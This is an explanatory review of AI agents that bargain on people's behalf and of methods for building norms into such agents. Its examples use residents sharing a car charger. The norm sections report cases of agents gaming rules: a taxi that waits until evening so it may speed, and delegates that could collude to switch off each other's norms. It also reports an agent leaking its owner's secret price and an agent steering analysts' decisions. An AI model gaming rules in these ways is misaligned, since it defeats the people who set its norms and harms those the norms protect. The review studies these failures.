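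How accurate an agent has to be depends on what its principal needs it for. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Jarrett and colleagues defined a good representative as one that acts so that the group's decision procedure reaches the same outcome as it would have with the person taking part. They fine-tuned language models to stand in for individuals in groups seeking consensus, and concluded that this was feasible.

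By this standard, a delegate that put Ana's values at 55 for the charger and 45 for the bay would still represent her perfectly, because the error doesn't change her deal with Ben. But that depends on Ben's values. If he valued the charger at 60 and the bay at 40, the same delegate would accept the bay and one charger night in eleven, which is worth 27 points to Ana, when accurate figures would have got her 67. A test against one set of partners therefore can't show that an agent will represent someone well against others. Comparing rankings directly, as Project Swap did, at least gives a result that doesn't depend on the partners.

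### Why missing information cost more than poor trading

Anthropic concluded that the agents in Project Swap traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their people. The charger example shows how this can happen. If both delegates know the true values but bargain so badly that they split every night in half, Ana gets 50 points instead of 80. If her delegate bargains flawlessly with the wrong values, as it did earlier, she gets 17.

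An agent that bargains poorly mostly misses good swaps, which the next agent can still propose. A skilled agent with the wrong ranking of its person's preferences will seek out bad swaps. It may give up a book the person would have loved for one she will never finish, and the longer it trades, the more chances it has to do so. Better bargaining cannot fix this, because the agent would still judge swaps by the wrong ranking. If this is typical, developers who want to improve delegates would gain more from a longer or better interview than from more training in negotiation. An agent that asks its questions well, using the methods described earlier, might not need a much longer interview.

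There is reason to be cautious about the outcome scores, which rely on a model's ranking of the books. Each person had ranked only ten books, so the researchers used the model to estimate how much people would like the book they ended up with. These scores are useful for comparing hundreds of simulated markets that differ only in their agents, but they are weaker evidence of how much people would have enjoyed their reading. If the ranking model and the trading agents make the same mistake about someone's taste, a bad swap will count as a good one. The 61 per cent figure doesn't have this problem because it compares the agent with what people reported.

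### Stronger models and tougher instructions

Project Deal gives the clearest evidence that a better model gets a better deal, because models were assigned to people at random in its two mixed markets. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
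| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

These price differences are large for a market where the median price was $12. People made five or six deals each in the real market, counting both purchases and sales. At that rate, a weaker agent would cost someone roughly $14 of a $100 budget, not counting the deals it failed to make. The same buyer and seller agreed on $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after letting several interested agents bid the price up. Haiku asked $40 for the ruby and came down to $35.

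The price estimates are a little less secure than the random assignment of models suggests, because which sales went through was not random. Anthropic notes that the estimates may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding promising partners. Finding better partners would still benefit Opus's principal, but it wouldn't be skill at haggling. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This comparison doesn't hold the items constant, so part of the gap may come from differences in what they were selling.

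Instructions made much less difference. One participant asked his agent to be nice and not haggle because the others were his colleagues, while another told his to negotiate hard and start with lowball offers. Items from sellers who wanted an aggressive agent sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the advantage fell to around $1, which could easily be due to chance. Buyers who wanted an aggressive agent paid slightly more than others, but that difference could also easily be due to chance.

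The agents followed at least some of the instructions people gave them. An employee called Rowan asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. It stayed in character and described wiping away a tear while negotiating over the folding bike.

In Project Deal, people chose their own instructions, and Claude decided from the transcripts which ones counted as aggressive. With only 69 people, a modest effect of aggressive instructions could have gone unnoticed. Project Swap is better evidence because the researchers changed the instructions and ran the same trading floors again. Changing the model shifted the outcome score by about 0.12, compared with about 0.02 for changing the instructions from cooperative to ruthless. Given how Anthropic built the scores, the sixfold difference is more informative than either number.

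These results are hard to reconcile with the negotiation competition, where warm prompts did clearly better. Anthropic acknowledges a similar tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed. The setting may explain part of the difference. A harsh agent in the competition scored nothing if its opponent walked away, but in an open market it could offer its snowboard to somebody else. The competitors had also put real effort into their prompts, while Anthropic's employees gave their instructions in a short interview. It is too early to conclude that instructions never matter, but telling a weak agent to be tough probably won't make up for its weakness.

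Every agent in both markets was a Claude model, so the agents may have reached agreement more easily than agents from different companies would. The price gaps also do not show how Opus would do against a rival developer's best model.

### Advisors, coaches and delegates

In Project Deal, people could not step in once their agents had started trading, so the project could not show whether stepping in helps. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game. They recruited 324 people online and analysed the 81 groups of three (243 people) in which everyone finished. Each group played three games in random order: one with an advisor that proposed moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own moves, and one with a delegate. All three assistants used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could use or ignore the help on every turn, and the others in their group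 could not tell whether they had used it.

The researchers assigned each player's chip values, so the agents had no personal preferences to learn. The results cover only what the players earned and which kind of help they liked. The last column of the table compares the groups with 72 groups that played without AI help in the earlier experiment and achieved 53.7 per cent of the best possible joint gains.

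| Help available | Players who would choose it again | Offers made with AI help | Change in share of best possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | 55% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | +8.4 points |

The remaining 21 per cent of players wanted no AI help. Groups with a delegate earned the most, but more than twice as many players preferred the advisor.

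The evidence for the delegate groups' gain is weaker than the abstract suggests by calling it significant. The comparison has a p-value of 0.033 on its own, but 0.10 after Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three such comparisons. They point out that estimates for individual players lean the same way, but this adds little because the individual estimate is a third of the group's. A further estimate, which adjusts for people who never used the delegate, is the individual estimate divided by the share of people who did. Players were also not randomly assigned to play with or without AI, since the groups without AI came from the earlier experiment. The recruitment, pay and game were the same, but the two sets of players may still have differed.

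Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's lead to a "human filter". All three kinds of help used the same model, but only the delegate's offers reached the other players unchanged. People who asked the advisor for an offer changed it 29 per cent of the time, more often to make the trade smaller than to make it bigger. Coached players changed only 30 per cent of their offers after getting feedback, and when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first answer 96 per cent of the time.

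The trades fit this explanation less well. In advisor games, 158 accepted trades began with an AI-assisted offer, compared with 160 in delegate games, and they created nearly the same joint gain on average. Most of the difference between the two kinds of game came from offers that people made without help, which created about 16 per cent more joint gain in delegate games. Perhaps the delegates' bolder offers encouraged everyone to make bolder offers. Or perhaps good bargainers were happy to take advice but unwilling to hand over control, so more of them played without help when a delegate was the only help available. Zhu and colleagues accept that this kind of selection explains at least part of the pattern. Response time may also have mattered, because the model took more than ten seconds of a sixty-second turn to reply, and players with an advisor or a coach then had to read the reply and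 decide what to do with it.

Players who never let the delegate make an offer earned 21.8 per cent of the group's best possible gains, slightly more than the 20.1 per cent earned by those who did. Players in the earlier games without AI earned 17.9 per cent. These results offer some reassurance that delegates won't exploit people who bargain for themselves, but they are less encouraging for someone deciding whether to use a delegate, who may benefit as much from other people's delegates as from her own. Players chose whether to let the delegate make offers, so the gap between those who did and those who didn't may only reflect who was better at the game.

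Those who preferred the advisor often said that they liked staying in control. The instructions deliberately didn't mention that the AI traded better than most people, so it was reasonable to be wary of a delegate they couldn't overrule. Their caution may also have had a benefit that the game couldn't measure, because the players were strangers using pseudonyms. Zhu and colleagues suggest that modest, even swaps help people show that they are trustworthy, which matters when they will deal with each other again. Ana and Ben will keep meeting on the stairs, so it may be sensible for Ana to give up a few points to avoid a year of awkwardness.

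### How the deals felt

In Project Deal, people with weaker agents got worse prices but felt much the same about their deals. Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku, the weaker model, averaged 4.06. On another seven-point scale, people were about a fifth of a point more satisfied with Opus's deals, a difference that chance could easily produce. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off.

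The fairness ratings support that conclusion less strongly than they appear to. On this scale, deals that were unfair to sellers and deals that were unfair to buyers can cancel out, leaving an average near 4. People also rated each deal on its own. The seller of the folding bike might rightly think $38 was fair for a broken bike, but his rating wouldn't reflect the $65 he could have received or the two additional deals a better agent would typically have closed.

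In a better test, the survey showed people the results of all four markets and asked them to rank what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 participants who had used Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. At least 20 would have had to choose Opus for the preference to be statistically significant. People may have noticed the difference a little, but the experiment was too small to tell.

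Another possibility is that the 11 preferred the particular things Haiku had found for them, even at a slightly worse price. An agent that pays $3 too much for a book its user has wanted for years has not represented her badly. Neither prices nor ratings are enough to judge a delegate. A fuller test would ask people to rank possible deals before the trading starts, then compare their rankings with the deals the agent made.

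The participants' general enthusiasm is harder to interpret. Most said they would take part again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. But they had volunteered to let an AI trade their belongings, they worked for the company that makes the AI, and they were spending their employer's money, mostly on cheap things. Eight of the 69 never started the survey and another nine didn't finish it. Those 17 may have been less pleased. Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot with a self-selected group, and says it didn't make the market especially competitive. A tenant whose agent had agreed to too high a rent would feel the loss every month, and would have far more reason to look for what went wrong.

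Giving people a say before a deal becomes final is an obvious remedy. Zhu and colleagues propose a "veto window", in which the delegate queues a trade, gives its reasons, and completes the trade unless the user objects. They haven't tested this, and they warn that the benefit will shrink if users feel they must check everything. A veto window would probably have helped the man with two snowboards, who needed only a glance to see the problem. It may help less when a user has to weigh the agent's reasons, because those reasons can change her mind.

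The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, a Russian news report, describes an Anthropic experiment on how an AI agent influences its users' decisions. Fifty specialists in causal data analysis used Claude to work out whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand its advisory programme. They faced four choices between two defensible options, such as measuring productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost. A secret coin toss decided which option the agent would argue for, and the researchers forbade it to mislead anyone. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected without its influence. When the agent argued against a view they had already stated, they switched in 60 per cent of cases. When they later explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the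 agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned where the arguments had come from.

The researchers deliberately gave the agent strong preferences, and the analysts who worked with it were faster and made fewer serious errors. The analysts were also choosing between methods for a fictional client, and people may be harder to sway about their own parking. Still, if trained analysts can adopt an agent's preference and remember it as their own, a principal's approval afterwards is weak evidence that the agent served her. Ana's delegate should ask her which deals she would prefer and record her answer before it tells her what it has agreed with Ben and why.

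## Writing norms into agents as rules

The trading experiments measured what agents did for the people they represented. An agent could do well on all those measures and still harm someone outside the deal. Suppose a third resident, Chloe, moves into Ana and Ben's building with an electric car and no delegate. The residents' association decides that she must have the charger one night in five.

### Why two loyal delegates would leave Chloe out

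Without the association's norm, Chloe would get nothing. Each delegate pursues its own principal's utility, and the Nash product multiplies only Ana's gain by Ben's. Over a month of 30 nights, a charger night is worth about 2.7 points to Ana and 1.3 to Ben. Giving one to Chloe would take those points from Ana or Ben and bring neither of them anything in return, so the deal would be inefficient for the pair. Better bargaining would not help Chloe, though less skilled delegates might leave some nights unused. Even if Ana gained one point of satisfaction from each night that Chloe charged, a loyal delegate would still keep the night for Ana, because charging is worth more to her.

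Suppose the delegates treat the norm as a fixed limit. They have 24 charger nights to divide instead of 30, and the highest Nash product still gives Ana all of those nights and Ben the bay. Ana's value falls from 80 to 64, while Ben's stays at 60. The association never decided that Ana alone should bear the loss of Chloe's nights, but she does because the charger was her side of the deal. Ben could compensate her with bay nights, but he would lose 2 points for each one and she would gain only 0.7.

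### Stating a norm for a machine

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with norms, has three basic operators: O for obligation, F for prohibition and P for permission. An action is forbidden if there is an obligation not to do it, and permitted if there is no such obligation. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, writes a norm's condition after a vertical bar, so F(stop | on road) forbids a car from stopping while it is on the road. A working norm also needs to specify whom it binds, when they must comply and what happens if they don't.

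Suppose a notice by the charger reads "Please move your car once it has charged, so that others can use the charger." A programmer might translate it like this:

| Part of the norm | Version for a machine |
|---|---|
| Whom it binds | any resident whose car is on the charger |
| Type | obligation |
| Action | unplug the car and move it |
| Condition | the battery has reached 100 per cent |
| Deadline | 30 minutes later |
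| Exception | the car may stay between 11 pm and 7 am |
| Consequence of a breach | the resident loses her next charger night |

The translation leaves out the reason for the rule. A resident who reads the notice can see that there is no hurry if nobody is waiting, and that moving her car a metre and still blocking the charger would help nobody. A program with only the table would penalise her for the delay but not for blocking the charger. It would also penalise somebody who had just gone into labour. And a delegate could keep the space by stopping the charging at 99 per cent, so that the obligation never began.

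The programmer also had to decide things that the notice left open, such as what counts as having charged. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) call norms that supply such definitions constitutive. Regulative norms then attach duties to what has been defined. In their example, several constitutive norms define what it means to get married, and regulative norms set out the rights and duties of married people. The paper uses permissions to describe exceptions.

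Chloe's norm needs the same care. If "one night in five" applies over a whole year, the delegates could give her 73 nights in a row while she is abroad. The association could instead require one night in every block of five, but she still couldn't choose which night. Liao and colleagues accept that people who write norms in advance won't foresee every situation. They point out that legislators have the same problem and amend the law when a new danger appears.

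### Four places to put a norm

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), norms limit an agent's options and a value system ranks those that remain. A designer can keep norms and values separate or mix them, depending on where in the system they put the norms.

The most secure option is to make the rule impossible to break. The charger's booking system could reserve every fifth night for Chloe and reject any other booking for that night, much as a spending cap in the payment system would have stopped the agent that paid $900 for a phone. The rule would hold whatever the delegates wanted and however well they understood it. But on those nights the charger would stand idle if Chloe was away, and nobody else could use it in an emergency unless the designer had foreseen one. This approach also works only for actions that pass through a system the association controls, so it couldn't stop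 a delegate from misleading Chloe about which night is hers.

A filter works at run time, between the delegate and the world. It removes the possible actions that would break a norm and lets the delegate choose among the rest. Alcaraz describes such a supervisor, by Neufeld and colleagues, and identifies two weaknesses. First, an action that is permissible now may make a breach unavoidable later. For example, a filter might let Ana's delegate book the first four nights of a block because the fifth is still free, and then an electrician might cut off the power on the fifth. Second, sometimes every available action breaks a norm, and the agent must pick one although it has never learned to tell a minor breach from a serious one.

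A designer can also subtract a penalty from the agent's reward each time it breaks a norm during training. The agent then learns to avoid breaking norms in situations that nobody listed, and to avoid actions that would lead to a breach several steps later. But it may still break a norm when the expected reward outweighs the penalty.

The last option is to state the norm in ordinary language, either in documents used to train the model or in the delegate's instructions. Developers of language models publish long documents about how their models should behave, and the association could add a page of its own. The text can include the reason for a rule, so a capable model has a chance of handling the woman in labour and the car that blocks the charger. However, the model may not comply, as when the owner's agent in Li and Shi's car sale gave away her secret minimum price. General wording can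 also be read in more than one way. "Be fair to other residents" doesn't specify whether Chloe should get six nights a month or two, and each of two delegates would have a reason to prefer the reading that favours its own principal.

For Chloe, the sensible combination of these options is probably a reserved night in the booking system and a written explanation that lets the delegates ask her to swap or release that night.

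### Constraints and penalties

A hard limit and a penalty correspond to two different optimisation problems. The constrained version is

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

and the penalty version is

maximise E[R] − λ · E[C].

E is the expected value, R is the principal's points, C is the number of breaches, d is the number of breaches the designer will tolerate, and λ is the number of points the designer deducts for each breach. In Chloe's case, C is how many of her six nights a month she misses, and d is zero.

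Suppose Ben has the bay and Ana's delegate decides about the charger. The delegate scores 64 if it complies and 80 minus six penalties if it keeps all 30 nights.

| Deduction for each missed night | Score for keeping every night | What the delegate does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 68 | keeps all 30 nights |
| 3 points | 62 | gives Chloe her six nights |

The switch comes at about 2.7 points, which is what one night is worth to Ana. Economists call this the shadow price of the constraint. Above it, the penalty and the constraint produce the same behaviour. Below it, the penalty achieves nothing at all. The deduction exists only in the delegate's score, so Ana would really enjoy all 80 points and Chloe would receive no compensation. (A sanction on Ana herself would be a different matter.)

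The two methods give different results in several situations. If Ana takes a job with a long commute and the charger becomes worth 120 points to her, each night is worth 4 points and a deduction of 3 no longer protects Chloe, but the constraint still does. Alcaraz rejects penalties for norms mainly because, if the reward has no upper limit, a large enough reward will eventually make a violation worthwhile. He also considers multiplying the reward by zero after a violation, but that would improve the score whenever the reward was negative, and it would treat two violations as no worse than one.

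The penalty works better than the constraint when full compliance is impossible. If the charger breaks down after three nights, no plan can give Chloe six, so the constrained problem has no solution. With a deduction of 3, the delegate would still give her the three available nights.

They also differ when the association tolerates a few breaches. Under a limit of three missed nights, Ana's delegate would miss exactly three. A flat deduction would not reliably produce that result, because the delegate would miss all six nights if the deduction were below the shadow price and none if it were above. The designer would have to start the deductions at the fourth missed night.

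### Conflicting norms and exceptions

Several parties may write norms for the same agent, and these norms may conflict. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes an adviser that treats each party's norms as a source of arguments. Each party, or "stakeholder", has an "avatar", a stored set of norms and claims that represents it when it can't be consulted.

In one example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The stakeholders supply the arguments.

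- The parents argue that smoking is bad behaviour, that the house should tell them about it, and that once it has told them it should leave the police out.
- The manufacturer argues that the house should not report its customers to the police unless the law requires it to.
- The legal system's argument is that a minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, and that the house should alert the police to illegal behaviour.
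- The child argues that smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal.

The program draws a graph in which some arguments attack others. It then looks for sets of arguments that do not attack one another and that counter-attack every outside attacker. The child's argument fails because the house has observed that the smoking was recreational. If the evidence had pointed to a medical purpose, the case for calling the police would have failed. Two sets remain, one that supports calling the police and one that combines the parents' and the manufacturer's reasons for not calling them.

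To choose between the sets, Liao and colleagues attach a value to each norm and rank the values, with legality at the top and health at the bottom. They then compare the sets in two ways. Under the first, a set wins if it can match or beat every value in the other set. Nothing outranks legality, so the house calls the police. The second compares the lowest-ranked value in each set. Both sets contain health, so they tie. The arguments narrow the choice, but the outcome still depends on the ranking and the rule for comparing sets, and Liao and colleagues assume that somebody has supplied the ranking.

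The 2023 version relies less on a ranking. It first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments already settle the matter. If they don't, it pools the stakeholders' norms, since one party may know something that changes another's conclusion. It applies rules about which stakeholder takes priority in the circumstances only if pooling fails. Liao and colleagues reject a majority vote. They also reject always putting the law first, because they doubt anyone would buy a device that reported its owner for every offence.

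The same method could handle exceptions to Chloe's norm. Ana's avatar might argue that she should keep the charger on a night when her mother is in hospital. Chloe's avatar might reply that the exception doesn't apply if the public charger is free. If it is free, the reply defeats the exception and the norm applies again. The program can also show Ana this chain of arguments, which gives her more information than a numerical penalty could. But every avatar needs its arguments in advance, and more than one outcome may remain acceptable.

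### Training an agent on the result of an argument

Jiminy, Liao and colleagues' adviser, recommends an action before the agent acts. Alcaraz argues that this requires a lot of computation at the moment of decision, exposes each stakeholder's private reasons, and cannot account for actions whose results are uncertain. His pipeline holds the debate during training instead. The agent acts, the avatars argue about whether the result broke a norm, and the agent receives a score of −1 for each violation. It learns from these scores as it does from rewards.

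His main example is a self-driving taxi that has stopped on a city road beside a nearly empty car park. One norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis may stop to pick up customers, and the police's avatar answers that this exception does not hold when there is parking nearby. So the norm applies, and the taxi has broken it.

The agent keeps a running estimate of the reward each action will bring and another of the violations. Alcaraz gives these figures for a taxi approaching a customer.

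| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one with the highest reward, which is driving on at 50. This is called lexicographic selection because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. With a penalty of 30 points per violation instead, stopping in the road would still have scored highest, at 70 points. Unlike a hard limit, lexicographic selection still works when every action breaks a norm, since the agent can pick the one with the fewest violations. But even a tiny difference in expected violations outweighs any reward, so Alcaraz adds an optional margin within which the agent treats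 actions as equally compliant.

He tested the pipeline on a simulated grid of 100 squares, where a taxi had to collect a passenger and take her to a building. The norms forbade driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road, with exceptions to the last two. After two million training steps, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation. In another version, a simulated human operator sometimes cancelled the exception that let a late taxi speed, and the agent learned to comply. In a third, an agent allowed one violation took a shortcut across the pavement and earned more than the strict agent.

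These results show that the parts work together, but only on a tiny map with three norms. The tests compared the strict agent only with the tolerant one, so they don't show that the pipeline does better than a well-chosen penalty. The agent also can't follow a norm it wasn't trained on, so an association that changed its rules would have to retrain its delegates. In return, the owner can remove the avatars after training, which keeps the stakeholders' reasons private. Investigators could reconnect the avatars after an accident.

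### Creating one's own exception

The norms in the taxi tests allowed a taxi to speed if it was running late with a passenger in the evening. This had an unwelcome result in a version of the test that penalized waiting only once the passenger was on board. The taxi waited until evening to pick her up and then drove fast, earning the highest possible score without violating any norms.

Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. An agent creates an exception to a norm so that it no longer has to comply. He gives the example of a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It lingers at a stop to take on more passengers, falls behind and then speeds. A delegate could do much the same to Chloe. If she forfeited any night she hadn't claimed by noon, it might learn to send her reminder at five to twelve.

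The remedy is to record whether the agent followed the norm, even when an exception excused it from doing so, and whether the agent was responsible for the exception. Alcaraz counts an agent as responsible if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. The agent's first priority is then to avoid violations, its second is to avoid relying on exceptions it is responsible for, and its last is to pursue reward. He compared several versions on six small test cases. An agent that only maximised reward behaved properly in one, the simplest version of the remedy worked in four, and the most elaborate worked in all six. The most elaborate version allows agents to trigger the exception for a good reason, such as when a household shares energy with its neighbours and so qualifies to buy more.

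Alcaraz built the cases by hand, made the outcome of each action certain, and calls his definition preliminary. He also warns that agents could work together to switch off each other's norms, which his method would miss. Suppose Ana may keep Chloe's night if the public charger is busy. Ben's delegate could book the public charger so that Ana's delegate could keep the night, and Ana could repay Ben with parking. Neither delegate would have created its own exception. This possibility is more worrying than the lone taxi when agents' job is to make deals with one another.

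### Choosing a norm by what it brings about

The association might have chosen a different norm. Montes, Sierra and colleagues work on what they call value engineering, which includes finding the set of norms that best promotes a value. (*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) cites their papers.) *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) formalizes the basic idea. A norm changes the outcomes of people's actions, as a tax changes how much money people receive on payday. The norm is aligned with a value to the extent that these changes lead to states that are better by that value, and a designer can compare two norms by how much better those states are.

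Suppose the value is that everyone in the building can get to work. Chloe needs the charger six nights a month to do so. The table shows the deal that the Nash product would give under each of four possible norms.

| Norm | Chloe's nights per month | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| Chloe may use any night that nobody has booked | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| Chloe must have one night in five | 6 | 64 | 60 |
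| Chloe must have one night in three | 10 | 53 | 60 |

The permission changes nothing, because Ana's delegate would book every night. A designer would miss this if they judged the permission by its generous wording or by how the residents behaved before they had delegates. With one night in three, Ana loses another 11 points and Chloe is no better able to get to work. On these figures, one night in five is the best choice.

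The method makes the reasons for a norm explicit, so people can dispute them. But somebody still has to choose the value and decide how to measure it. If the association cared about equal shares instead, one night in three would look better. The designer must also predict how agents will respond to each norm. The taxi that waited for evening shows how easily those predictions can fail.

### Training a language model with moral rewards

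The agents in Alcaraz's tests learned only from their simulated grid. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) built a norm directly into the training of a language model. They used Gemma2-2b-it, a model small enough to run on personal devices, and had it play the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

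The prompt always asked for the highest possible score, but the experimenters varied the reward that the model received in training.

| Training reward | How it works | What the model learned against a tit-for-tat opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Game | the model's own points | to defect |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting against a player who has just cooperated, otherwise 0 | to cooperate, and almost never break the norm |
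| Utilitarian | both players' points added together | to cooperate |
| Game and deontological | own points, with the same deduction of 3 | to cooperate about half the time, while avoiding breaches of the norm |

A tit-for-tat player copies its opponent's last move. The last row shows the kind of penalty described earlier. It worked in this game because defecting gains at most one extra point per round, which is less than the deduction. If betraying a cooperator earned 10 points instead of 4, the immediate gain would be 7, and the same deduction might not be enough.

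Tennant and colleagues also trained a model to be selfish, then switched to a moral reward halfway through training. This partly reversed the selfish behavior, which suggests that developers could correct an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

When tested on four other games with different payoffs, the model with the deontological reward still almost never defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian model cooperated whatever happened, even in a game where the players could earn the highest total only by defecting. It seems to have learned to cooperate rather than to work out what would benefit both players. A norm about conduct may therefore transfer to new games more easily than a goal about welfare. The norm is also easier to apply because it depends only on the other player's last move, whereas the utilitarian reward depends on both players' payoffs.

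The evidence for transfer is still limited. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games are too similar to the training game to show that a model has learned a general principle. One of Tennant and colleagues' own checks supports this objection. Their prompts called the two moves "action1" and "action2", and the model's behaviour changed when they swapped the meanings of these labels after training. The model had apparently tied what it learned to the labels. Such a model might not recognise an unclaimed charger night as the same kind of situation.

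*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that earlier studies found ethical constraints could encourage cooperation but make models easier for self-interested agents to exploit. This risk depends on the norm. The deontological norm protects only players who have just cooperated, so an agent that follows it may defect against a player who has just defected, and in the tests the model mostly did. The utilitarian model had no such defence. A delegate trained that way would probably keep giving up Ana's charger nights to a neighbour who never gave anything back.

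## Learning norms from what others do and punish

A residents' association can write down a rule about Chloe's nights, but neighbours also expect many things of each other that nobody writes down. Suppose that when someone in Ana and Ben's building is driving home with a nearly flat battery, a friend hangs a red tag on the charger and everyone else leaves it free. Ana's delegate decides each evening whether her car should take the charger. No document mentions the tag, so the delegate has to work out what it means from what the neighbours do.

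### From "is done" to "ought to be done"

An AI agent can't tell just by counting what people do, however long it counts, whether they are following a rule or all simply like acting that way. For example, a record of Sunday washing in the laundry room would fit either explanation. The agent therefore needs assumptions about how norms show up in behaviour.

One sign of a norm is that people give up something they want. If a neighbour with a low battery drives past a free charger because it has a tag on it, a shared rule would explain why. Complaints are another sign, since people seldom leave angry notes about a mere habit. Sometimes a person or a committee also announces the rule, although the announcement is weak evidence if the neighbours ignore it. Such evidence supports the conclusion that the group's members treat an act as required or forbidden, but it cannot show that they are right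 to do so.

### Working out a rule from restraint

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built a learner that infers norms from other agents' restraint. (A Markov game is a model in which several agents act step by step in a changing world.) Their agents live in a simulated orchard beside a river and earn reward by eating apples, which grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory, and its appearance marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

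The learner starts with 68 candidate rules, written in a formal language much like the deontic notation described earlier. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated them by combining features of the orchard with numerical thresholds. The rules range from sensible ones, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river once it is more than 30 per cent dirty, to absurd ones, such as a ban on moving while facing east. The learner initially gives each rule a probability of 0.05.

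The learner then assumes that all the other agents pursue their own goals within a shared set of rules that they know for certain. This is a simplification, because the others may also be unsure of the rules. But it means the learner doesn't have to guess what each agent believes, and can combine evidence from all of them to work out one set of rules.

Whenever another agent acts, the learner estimates how likely that action would be if a given rule were in force. To do this, it plans as the other agent would. It calculates the long-run value of each available action, subtracts a penalty if the action breaks the rule, and assigns higher probabilities to better actions, using the same exponential formula as the Bradley-Terry model. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the rule is in force.

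Ana's delegate could learn about the red tag this way. Suppose a neighbour called Dev comes home with a low battery and finds the charger free but tagged. Taking it would be worth 3 to him, measured in multiples of the noise in his choices, and breaking a rule would cost him 6. If there is no rule, he leaves the charger alone with probability 0.047. If there is one, taking it is worth −3 overall, and he leaves it alone with probability 0.953. He drives on, and the delegate computes

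P(rule given restraint) = (0.05 × 0.953) / (0.05 × 0.953 + 0.95 × 0.047) ≈ 0.51.

| What the delegate sees next | Its belief in the rule |
|---|---|
| Another neighbour with a low battery also leaves the tagged charger | 0.955 |
| A third neighbour with a low battery takes it anyway | 0.51 |

The inference depends on what Dev wanted. If his battery had been full and plugging in had been a nuisance worth −3, he would have left the charger alone with probability 0.953 even without a rule. The delegate's belief in the rule would then have risen only from 0.05 to 0.052. Ten such evenings would raise it to about 0.08, whereas a delegate that only counted how often he left the charger alone would record ten clear cases of compliance.

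The learner then uses these beliefs to plan. One version obeys every rule to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.95. With this threshold, Ana's delegate would start respecting the tag after seeing the second neighbour respect it and stop after seeing the third ignore it, so a single observation can change its behaviour. Another version draws a set of rules at random according to their probabilities, follows them for several steps and draws again, which lets it try out rules it is unsure of. In both versions, the agent treats breaking a prohibition as a penalty while it looks for apples. When an obligation falls due, the agent stops looking, does what is required and then resumes.

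### Fast learning, forgotten duties and pointless rules

In the main test, a learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran each condition 13 times. The table shows the averages for the version that waits for a probability of 0.95.

| Steps watched | Share of real norms it had accepted | Share of accepted rules that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
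| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

The learner found most of the norms within 300 steps, which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast with the millions that trial-and-error methods need. But their learner had a considerable advantage, because it started with a list that included the correct norms and a reasonably accurate model of the orchard, and it could see everything that everyone did.

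The last column is more worrying, because watching for longer made the learner accept more false rules along with the true ones. Some of these are harmless. For example, a cleaner who must clean the river when dirt reaches 30 per cent loses nothing by also believing that she must clean it at 40 per cent. Others restrict the agent for no reason. The share of accepted rules that were real was lowest, at 6 per cent, in an orchard with only one real norm.

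Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether norms persist as the population changes. Six agents lived for a fixed time, and a newcomer that knew none of the norms replaced each one that died. The limit on picking apples passed from one generation to the next even when agents lived for only 50 steps. But the agents collectively forgot duties even with lifespans of 600 steps. A newcomer could learn the cleaner's duty only from the one other cleaner. The agents also redrew their rules every ten steps, so a cleaner on its way to the river might draw a set without that duty and turn back for apples. The newcomer would then have no example to learn from.

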